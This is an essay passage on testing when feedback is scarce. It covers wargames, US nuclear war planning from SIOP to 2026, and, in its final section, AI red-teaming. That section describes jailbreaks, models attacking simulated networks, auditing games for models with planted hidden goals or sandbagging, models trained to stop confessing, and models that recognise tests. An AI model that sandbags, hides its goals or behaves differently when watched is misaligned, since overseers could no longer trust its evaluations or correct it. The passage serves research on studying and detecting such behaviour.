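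Van Riper's forces sank 16 American ships early on, including an aircraft carrier, according to a newspaper column that Jarvik (2006) reposted. The referees stopped play and restored the fleet, which was sensible because nobody would otherwise have learned anything from the rest of a very expensive exercise. They then ordered Van Riper to turn on his anti-aircraft radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and forbade him to shoot down the aircraft bringing American troops ashore. He gave up his command halfway through and said that the organisers had scripted the game to validate the new ideas. The Pentagon had promised "free play", but the military command that ran the exercise conceded in a report released years later that the restrictions had in the end scripted an American victory.

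The sinking of the fleet was a real test of the new ideas, though it was one result in one simulation and may have owed something to luck or to the software. The American victory that followed wasn't a real test, because Van Riper was no longer allowed to take actions that might have prevented it. People with an interest in a good result controlled the conditions, as in the airport tests that local staff ran on their own checkpoints.

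### What senior players said

Researchers have recently gone back to the Cold War games for data. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972 to study why players were so reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Senior officials and officers played in many of these games, and the debriefs recorded the players' reasons. Players cited fear of retaliation or escalation in twelve games. In nine, they said that nuclear weapons would not be militarily useful, and in eight they worried about their country's reputation. They gave ethical reasons in only two or three games, and in one they wanted to avoid setting a precedent.

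Some scholars think that leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 because of a moral taboo. Ludvik, who reviewed Pauly's study, infers from the near-absence of ethical talk that few policymakers shared it. That inference goes a little too far, because people may not mention a reason that everyone in the room takes for granted. A country that used nuclear weapons would also lose its reputation partly because others thought the act was wrong.

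Ludvik's other criticisms are harder to answer. He finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one game, for example, players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in the fighting and that using them might lead to escalation, but Pauly counted only the second reason. Many of the scenario descriptions are also very short, and one is just "Poland crisis". If that scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect the players to use nuclear weapons, and we learn very little from their restraint.

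At least one game was a more demanding test, because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks. Pauly also found that senior players were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. If that difference holds generally, games and surveys that rely on students or the public will overstate how readily leaders would use nuclear weapons.

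### Playing the same game many times

Each of the 26 games had its own scenario and players, so nobody can tell which of these differences led players to decide differently. RAND was already trying to fix this by 1990. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a crisis game that researchers could rerun after changing one variable.

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Next-generation wargames*, proposed running war games as experiments, with many players and careful records. Their game, SIGNAL, has board and online versions. Three invented countries, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for territory and resources. The rules decide what happens, so the game has no control group of umpires. Lakkaraju and Reddie explain that the researchers randomly assigned players to opponents and to one of two conditions. The nuclear countries had only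 traditional nuclear weapons in one condition, while in the other they also had precise low-yield weapons and weapons that damage electronics. Two sessions in December 2018, with students, academics and nuclear-policy professionals, produced 32 games, more than Pauly found for fifteen years of the Cold War.

Critics of low-yield nuclear weapons fear that leaders would be more willing to use them. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) studied the question using the war game SIGNAL and found no statistically significant difference in nuclear use between the two conditions.

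Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players through a crisis between two nuclear powers. Each group learned that its own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to a cyberattack, that it had a way to attack the other side's system, both, or neither. Doubts about their own system did not lead players to strike first before they lost the ability to, contrary to what many strategists had feared. The greater danger came from groups that could attack the other side's system, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that the danger also depends on how a country builds its networks, since highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear use.

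These experiments have far fewer observations than players, because people in a group influence each other and each group therefore counts as one observation. In groups of four to six, 580 players make roughly 100 to 145 groups, or about 30 for each of the four conditions. If groups used nuclear weapons in 20% of games under one condition, researchers comparing 30 games in each of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the other condition raised the rate to about 55%. They could easily miss a smaller but still frightening increase. In *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of randomised games by the think tank CSIS, a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies of experienced players, but an effect could have gone undetected for the same reason.

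Repetition and random assignment also help with the objection that players face no real consequences. This may make them reckless, or cautious if their superiors are watching. If the distortion is the same in games with and without a new weapon, it cancels out when researchers compare them. They can then learn whether the weapon makes nuclear use more likely, even if players use nuclear weapons far more often than real leaders would. But the distortion might differ if players are especially curious to try a new weapon when nobody will die from it.

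Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games come closer than other methods to how people actually make such decisions. That is a good reason to use games rather than surveys in which people answer alone. They also advise researchers on recruiting players and avoiding bias.

Random assignment can't correct a fault in the scenario, because every group plays the same scenario. *Politically unthinkable* examines why nuclear weapons get used in scenarios but not in practice, and suggests that designers leave out the political obstacles a real leader would face. Researchers could test this by asking people who disagree about nuclear strategy to write rival scenarios, then comparing the results.

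### Language models as players

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play a crisis game hundreds of times at little cost. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

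At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

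In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of cases and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne thinks the deadline overcame a restraint GPT-5.2 had learned in training, but he acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

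The design probably pushed the models towards violence. Their instructions gave leaders personalities, including an unpredictable one. In some scenarios the models were told that an opportunity might not come again, and accidents could only make things worse. A model trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction may also treat such instructions as a role to play. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* praises the study's design but objects to commentators who took the study as proof that AI in military systems must create new routes to escalation.

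Payne had no human players, so any comparison with people has to come from other studies. He cites two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several earlier models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by small changes in the scenario.

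Payne offers two explanations for why the models used nuclear weapons so readily when no leader has done so since 1945. The models may lack the fear that restrains people, or people may be less restrained than they seem, since we have only seen the crises that happened to end well. Records of a war game survive even if the game ends in nuclear war, so that kind of selection effect can't explain the restraint Pauly found in past games. Fear of dying in the crisis can't explain it either, because the players were in no physical danger, although they may have brought habits of caution from their jobs. The comparison is rough, because many of the old scenarios may have been much milder than Payne's, but it suggests that the difference lies partly in the players.

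Running a thousand more games between models would therefore measure precisely how those models behave, but planners need to know how presidents would behave. Researchers could give officials and models identical scenarios, with and without a deadline, and check whether the deadline changes both groups' decisions in the same way. If it did, they would have some reason to use models to explore variations that officials have no time to play. Even then, they would not have compared the models with people in real crises.

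For Schelling's original purpose, the players don't need to resemble real leaders. If a model makes a move that a planning staff had never considered, the staff can examine it on its merits, as they would if a colleague on the Red team had made it.

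## US nuclear war plans from 1960 to today

In 1960 American officers wrote the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which combined all the country's plans for a large nuclear war. The United States has kept such a plan ever since, and no president has ordered an attack under it. With no results to learn from, the planners have mostly used calculation to decide how many weapons to aim at each target.

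### One plan for three services

Before 1960 the Air Force, Navy and Army each planned their own nuclear attacks, and some of their targets overlapped. President Eisenhower approved a joint planning staff in Nebraska to write one target list and one plan. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) uses the staff's declassified histories to describe how it worked. The staff's director was General Thomas Power, who also ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. Most of his planners came from SAC and used its methods.

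The Navy was suspicious because its new Polaris submarines were about to carry nuclear missiles. In *Interview with Gerry Miller* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986), Miller remembers a serious contest between SAC and the Navy over who would control them. The interviewer replies that General Kent, who had worked on the proposal for the Air Force, insisted that it only wanted to coordinate targets.

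Civilian leaders gave the planners little direction. The historian David Alan Rosenberg finds in *More Bang for the Buck* (Naval Historical Center, 1994) that the United States had no detailed national policy for using nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974. Eisenhower believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union was to start one, so he saw little reason to ask for a smaller attack. Between 1959 and 1961, the American stockpile grew from 12,305 weapons to more than 23,000.

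The first plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. According to National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), a full pre-emptive attack would have sent more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the Joint Chiefs estimated about 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. The plan's sixteen options differed mainly in how much warning time the United States would have to launch more forces. The head of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all communist countries alike, even any that had stayed out of the war.

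Rosenberg's article *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) made the early objections to the plan widely known. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited the planners in November 1960 and reported "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". One bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki, but the new plan assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Soviet city of that size. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy, pointed out that even the damage to facilities at Hiroshima would not have met the planners' standard of destruction. Army and Navy commanders also worried about fallout on their own troops and on friendly countries.

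Burke was competing with the Air Force for money and missions, so his criticism warrants some caution. Kistiakowsky had no such stake and reached much the same conclusion. Eisenhower admitted that Kistiakowsky's briefing had frightened him, but he had only two months left in office. Power was unimpressed by the critics and kept to his existing guidance.

### How a percentage becomes a number of warheads

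Much of the overkill came from the rules for damage expectancy, the required probability that an attack destroys a target. If each of n weapons independently has a chance p of destroying the target, then:

damage expectancy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every weapon fails. The value of p depends on whether a weapon arrives and on whether it then does enough damage. If 75% of weapons arrive and 80% of those do enough damage, p is 0.6. For a list of 1,000 targets, this gives:

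| Weapons per target | Damage expectancy | Weapons needed | Targets destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 84% | 2,000 | 840 |
| 3 | 94% | 3,000 | 936 |
| 4 | 97% | 4,000 | 974 |

Meeting an 80% requirement takes 2,000 weapons. Meeting a 90% requirement takes another 1,000, which destroy 96 more targets. The next 1,000 destroy only 38 more. SIOP-62 required 95% assurance for targets that directly threatened the continental United States, and Rosenberg found evidence that planners sought as much as 97% for the first 200 aiming points.

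Phil Walton, a former Air Force missile officer, defends the practice in a comment below Unredacted's article. He recalls that fewer than half of the early bombers and missiles were on alert at any time, so planners had to cover each important target with several kinds of weapon. The formula partly supports him, since it would take five weapons to reach 90% if p were only 0.4. But Walton takes the required percentage and the definition of destruction for granted, and Burke and Kistiakowsky had objected that the planners' standards were too strict.

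The percentages gave SAC precise feedback on whether its plan met the requirement, and its officers could ask for more weapons if it fell short. They could not check whether a Soviet leader who expected to lose 936 targets would behave more cautiously than one who expected to lose 840. In 1956 the Navy had started to look for the smallest set of targets that the United States could threaten to destroy and still deter the Soviet Union. That was a better question, though a short list also suited the Navy, which was about to put missiles on submarines. Neither service had much evidence about how large a threat would deter Soviet leaders.

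The rules were also meant to destroy Soviet weapons before they could reach the United States, and planners could at least estimate how well an attack would do this. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs calculated that even a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only about 42% of the Soviet Union's long-range attack forces, and the rest could still have devastated American cities.

Decades later, researchers interviewed former Soviet generals and defence officials. Burr reports that the interviewees had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis, and for years had thought they needed an option to strike first themselves. This suggests that a very large American attack plan could have encouraged the attack it was meant to deter, a possibility that damage expectancy leaves out. But the interviewees had not seen the American plan, so their fears don't show that a smaller American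 force would have reassured them.

### The fires that planners left out

The planners' estimate of p was also too low, because they counted only damage from blast. A nuclear explosion also gives off intense heat, which can start thousands of fires that merge into a firestorm. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents documents on the subject and the findings of Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire*. Eden says that firestorms double the damage from modern nuclear weapons, by a very conservative estimate. She also concludes that a firestorm would reach two to five times farther than the blast damage (Stanford FSI, *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*).

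People inside government had known about the problem from the start. In 1952 analysts at RAND expected a five-megaton bomb to cause a firestorm up to four miles from the explosion. In November 1960 an aide to Defence Secretary Thomas Gates wrote to Power that, by counting only blast, he was perhaps overstating the number of weapons he needed. Burke and Kistiakowsky made the same complaint.

Power's staff replied in a June 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur", because the spread of fire depends on too many conditions. They cited Nagasaki as a city where the bomb had caused no firestorm, though Eden disputes this. Their argument has some force if planners need to be sure of destroying a target, since they then can't rely on an uncertain effect. But counting that effect as zero underestimates the average damage. Suppose blast gives each weapon a 60% chance of destroying a target,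 and fire destroys half of the targets that survive the blast. Each weapon's chance of destroying its target then rises to 80%, and two weapons are enough to exceed 90% instead of three.

Leaving out fire is even harder to defend in estimates of civilian deaths. It makes a plan more certain to work, but it also understates how many people the plan would kill.

Eden attributes the omission to how organisations choose which problems to solve. The Air Force came out of the Second World War committed to precision bombing, which meant destroying particular buildings with blast. Its analysts developed a numerical system that predicted blast damage well, and they used nuclear tests to improve it. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, officials made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the effect of blast on it. The tests therefore taught the analysts little about fire, whose effects still seemed unpredictable.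 CISAC's *Whole World on Fire* summarises her broader point, that professional organisations can misunderstand the world by concentrating on what they do well.

In a hostile Physics Today review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, a reviewer who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons complains that newcomers sometimes "discover" what specialists have long known and then suspect a conspiracy. The first half of that complaint is fair, since specialists did know about fire. But Eden doesn't need a conspiracy to explain why that knowledge never got into the calculations, because routine and specialisation are enough.

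The planners came close to including fire damage in their calculations. In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that it could be as predictable as blast damage, and Brode's group developed a method that planners could have used. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research. The objection that fire was too unpredictable had weakened a great deal by then, but Colley also argued that measuring it would make no difference. He told Eden that "fire is gravy", because it only makes everything worse. However, an accurate estimate would have mattered to anyone trying to work out how few weapons were enough.

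### What presidents asked for and what they got

Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, wanted a plan that could spare cities at the start of a war. He argued that this restraint would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities too. The Joint Chiefs wrote new guidance, and Power's staff produced SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. It had five main attack options, the first two aimed at military forces away from cities. The staff claimed it allowed as many as 4,000 possible courses of action, counting every variation.

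The rules for how much damage to inflict hardly changed. The guidance required a 90% expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70% of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. A president could now choose which parts of the attack to launch, but each part was still enormous. Burr concludes that Kennedy and McNamara did not get the flexibility they thought they needed.

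The staff's own history gives two good objections to McNamara's idea. Nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would accept his reasoning, and a limited nuclear war needs central control, which the first explosions would probably disrupt or destroy. McNamara had no evidence to answer either objection, but both apply equally to any confident claim about how a nuclear war would go, including the claim that a massive plan deters best.

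President Nixon heard a briefing on the SIOP a week after taking office in 1969. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr 2005) follows the five-year search for smaller options that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger then began. The search led to a 1974 directive for commanders to prepare a range of attacks, from limited to major. Decision-makers did not receive these options until the late 1970s and early 1980s. President Carter went further in Directive 59 of 1980, calling for plans that could control a long nuclear war in stages, with more emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders and military forces.

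The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) notes that presidents kept asking for more choices while civilians did not scrutinise the officers who chose the targets. The officers could satisfy a request for a limited option by adding one, without removing anything from the main attack, and outsiders had almost no way of noticing this. GAO, Congress's auditor, had to rely on officials' accounts when it described the planning process in 1991, because it had no access to the policy documents or the details of the plans.

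### The review of 1989–91

That changed inside the Pentagon when Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, backed a review by a small group of civilians under Franklin Miller. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the review in his history *The Bomb* (2020). Miller's staff went to Nebraska and, unlike earlier civilians, could question the planners about individual targets and the weapons assigned to them. They found 689 weapons aimed at Moscow. They also learned that the planners started with the weapons they had and found targets for them, instead of first working out how many weapons the president's guidance required.

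If that is right, high damage expectancy requirements justified more warheads, and planners then added targets to use them. An April 1991 Los Angeles Times report, *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, supports Kaplan on this. It describes how the Pentagon had expanded the target list for decades to keep pace with warhead production, and quotes a former senior official who complained that planners seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole".

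The other main figure, General Lee Butler, became the Joint Chiefs' director of strategic plans in July 1989 and took over SAC and the planning staff in January 1991, according to Citizendium's *Lee Butler*. Both had been Power's posts, but Butler agreed with the critics and later spoke of the plan's "grotesque excesses".

The reformers dropped targets in Eastern European countries that had left the Soviet bloc. They also changed the rules that had put four or more weapons on some underground command centres, and lowered damage requirements they considered needlessly high. In Kaplan's account, the number of weapons the plan required fell from about 12,000 to just under 6,000.

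The Cold War was ending at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the review achieved by itself. The targets in Eastern Europe would surely have been dropped anyway. But the end of the Cold War did not expose the fault in the four-weapon rule, which had been just as wasteful in 1961. Kistiakowsky had criticised the same kind of rule thirty years earlier, after one visit, but he could only advise a president who was about to leave office. Miller had the defence secretary's support, and Butler could change the plan himself. Similarly, airport testers' findings led to repairs mainly when they reached someone with the power to act.

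Secrecy makes it hard to tell how long the reforms lasted. In 2004 the National Security Archive still could not say whether Butler's changes had taken hold.

### After the SIOP

The Pentagon retired the name SIOP in 2003, and the plan became OPLAN 8044 and later OPLAN 8010. Its details are as secret as before, but officials describe the guidance behind it. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Biden administration did not order any increase in deployed weapons in its 2024 guidance, which left that decision to President Trump.

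In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, previewed a new review of nuclear strategy. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), the review will recommend more limited options, which probably means more types of small nuclear weapon for battlefield use. Colby argued that a president would probably refuse to order a huge attack over a regional dispute, so threatening one isn't credible.

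NBC News reported that the review would also give less weight to damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used in retaliation. This could matter more than the new weapons, because much of the case for a larger force rests on that requirement. Under damage limitation, the number of warheads the United States needs depends on what its opponents build. If China adds 300 missile silos and the rules call for two warheads on each, American planners need 600 more warheads, even if China is no harder to deter.

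Some people in Congress object strongly because they think superiority in large weapons makes a threat to use small ones believable, since an opponent who would lose the bigger war will not risk it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) calls Colby and Correll's approach as untested as any other, which seems fair to both sides. Colby's options are meant to avoid uncontrollable escalation, as McNamara also hoped to do, and the planners' objections from the early 1960s still apply. In the 1983 war game Proud Prophet, the players tried limited nuclear strikes and the game ended in general war.

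New START, the treaty that legally capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing the limits for another year. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he said "if it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

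The United States could add warheads fairly quickly. It has 400 land-based missiles deployed with one warhead each, and about half could carry three, which would add about 400 warheads. Congress has paid for reopening missile tubes on submarines and has told the Pentagon to plan for loading more warheads on the land-based missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, warned that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries added warheads.

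The treaty also provided a kind of feedback that is rare in this field. Each side regularly told the other how many weapons it had and could send inspectors to check. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, warns that without this information and the treaty's channel for talks, planners will tend to assume the worst. Much of this feedback was lost earlier, when inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023.

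The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Planners cannot learn from this how many warheads Russia has loaded since February.

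### The case for leaving the plan alone

Defenders of continuity can argue that deterrence depends on what other governments believe. Allies may take any sudden change as a sign that the American promise to protect them is weakening, and some could build their own bombs. An opponent may read the same change as weakness or as preparation for an attack. Nobody can try out a new plan on a small scale first, and planners might discover a mistake only in a war. Colby and Correll seem to accept part of this argument, since they said the country's public policy on when it would use nuclear weapons will stay the same.

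Hasty changes to the plan also carry a practical risk, because they could introduce errors that nobody would notice. The plan has to time thousands of weapons so that they don't destroy each other on the way to their targets. SIOP-63 took eight months to prepare after the guidance arrived.

These are good reasons to be careful with public commitments and with forces that other countries can see, but they are much weaker as a defence of the secret rules. Allies were unlikely to know that planners had aimed a fourth weapon at a bunker, so it probably didn't make them feel safer. The cuts of 1991 didn't lead to an attack on the United States or its allies, although that is another non-event and proves little.

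Some changes can be tested without a war. Miller's staff found the excess by reading the plan and asking the planners how they had reached their numbers. Without moving any warheads, a second team could recalculate the damage with fire included, or work out how many weapons the president's guidance would require without being told how many were available.

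## Red teams and blind tests of AI models

Nuclear planners can't try out their plans on a real opponent, but AI safety researchers can test today's models directly. They can repeat a task a thousand times, change one sentence of the instructions, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and measure the activity inside it. They can't yet test whether the methods that restrain these models would work on the systems many of them fear most, which would be far more capable than any that exist.

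### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, think this gap is fatal. Engineers usually learn by trial and error. Early submarines flooded, crashed and exploded, and engineers made later ones safe partly by learning from those failures. If a superhuman AI escaped control, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so people have to succeed on the first try that matters.

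Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that warning signs will help. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online material for their book, uses the example of the Titan, a tourist submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Its operator, OceanGate, relied on sensors to warn of damage. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations objected that sensors were not enough when a hull could fail within milliseconds, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate kept diving. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies similarly measure a great deal without a theory for identifying which readings are dangerous.

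Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He agrees that alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, must work on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can reproduce on a small scale the failures they worry about, and work towards standards for understanding a model's inner workings that nobody meets yet. But nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds a more powerful system, and no experiment makes it obvious which small failures resemble the large one. Christiano concludes that the missing feedback makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not for science.

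The Titan accident fits Christiano's account at least as well as Yudkowsky and Soares's. Someone inside the company understood the danger five years earlier, and management overruled him. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the person who saw the danger could rely on a mature branch of engineering, and that nobody can make such a specific prediction about a superhuman AI. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much failures in weaker systems resemble failures in stronger ones. Researchers can test part of this by predicting how well a safety method will work on the next generation of models and then checking. Several correct predictions in a row would favour Christiano, especially if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last, but they wouldn't test the step to a system that could defeat the people overseeing it.

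### How a model red team works

Many red teams look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. The testers write many prompts, often with another model's help, and collect the ones that work. The developer then trains the model to refuse them, and the testers try again with new prompts.

OpenAI had both its own staff and outsiders do this for GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 60% chance of getting past Astra at least once, and would almost certainly get past Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk, so an attacker who keeps trying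 may get caught. The percentages also cover only the attacks in OpenAI's set, and an attacker may think of others.

Training against whatever the red team finds can also hide a fault without removing it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and found that the models often confessed when asked. They then built an automated red team to extract confessions, rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. The models confessed far less often but still showed the behaviours. The researchers had deliberately kept examples of the behaviours in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how often a developer would produce this result by accident.

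### Twelve runs against one network

Other red teams turn the safeguards off to find out what a model could do without them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated computer networks and has models attack them. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack on one network, The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, but the network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately included a way in.

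AISI then spent five months building a harder test network, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task. Each model started with no login details on a computer connected to the network. It had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's systems, and it received no other guidance.

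| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier simulations.

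Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The designers also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get the foothold. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

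Twelve successes in twelve runs are fairly precise evidence about this one network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about how many other networks the model could take over because, as with war games, repeating one scenario doesn't correct for anything unusual about it. Real networks are usually larger and often rely on cloud services, which gives an attacker more ways in but also more to work through.

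The test changed what the testers believed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, told organisations to reassess their defences.

A test that the best models always pass can no longer measure improvement, except in speed and cost. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category, so the test can still measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved a smaller share of the medium challenges (30%) than of the hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge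 is for a model.

### Searching for a flaw that someone planted

Testers can see whether a model gets the password in a simulated attack. If they suspect it has a hidden aim, they usually can't check whether they are right, because nobody knows what aims the model has. An auditing game solves this by having one group train a flaw into a model. Other people search for the flaw without knowing what it is, and the first group scores their answers.

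In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind test in which four teams investigated a model that the company had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the teams found it. One technique from that work is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

That game had no innocent models, so it could not show how often auditors would accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Some performed badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The others performed normally but had odd habits meant to mislead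 the auditors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. The team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. It got most of the models wrong both times. Odd behavior made the innocent models look suspicious, and one real sandbagger went undetected by imitating a weaker model.

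The auditors were much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability. This training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do can give every model this training before measuring it, without identifying the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues recommend roughly this for now. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. With ten models and one team of auditors, they also could not estimate a reliable success rate.

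*AuditBench* used far more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent search for the behaviours. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
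| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many examples | 58.0% |
| Also prompts to write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Also opening words forced into the model's reply, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Also a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three most successful techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use or could not tell apart from noise. A researcher who tested only whether the output contained the right clue would therefore overrate such a tool.

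The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they planted it using invented documents that described it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared when they used example conversations and then trained the model hard against confessing. A flaw that arose during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted behaviour, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an audit would catch one. A real auditor also has no one to confirm which of ten guesses is correct.

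### When a model recognises a test

Testers want to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leading models could detect evaluations and behaved differently as a result. Screeners at one American airport could also detect tests, because they recognised the bag that testers always used.

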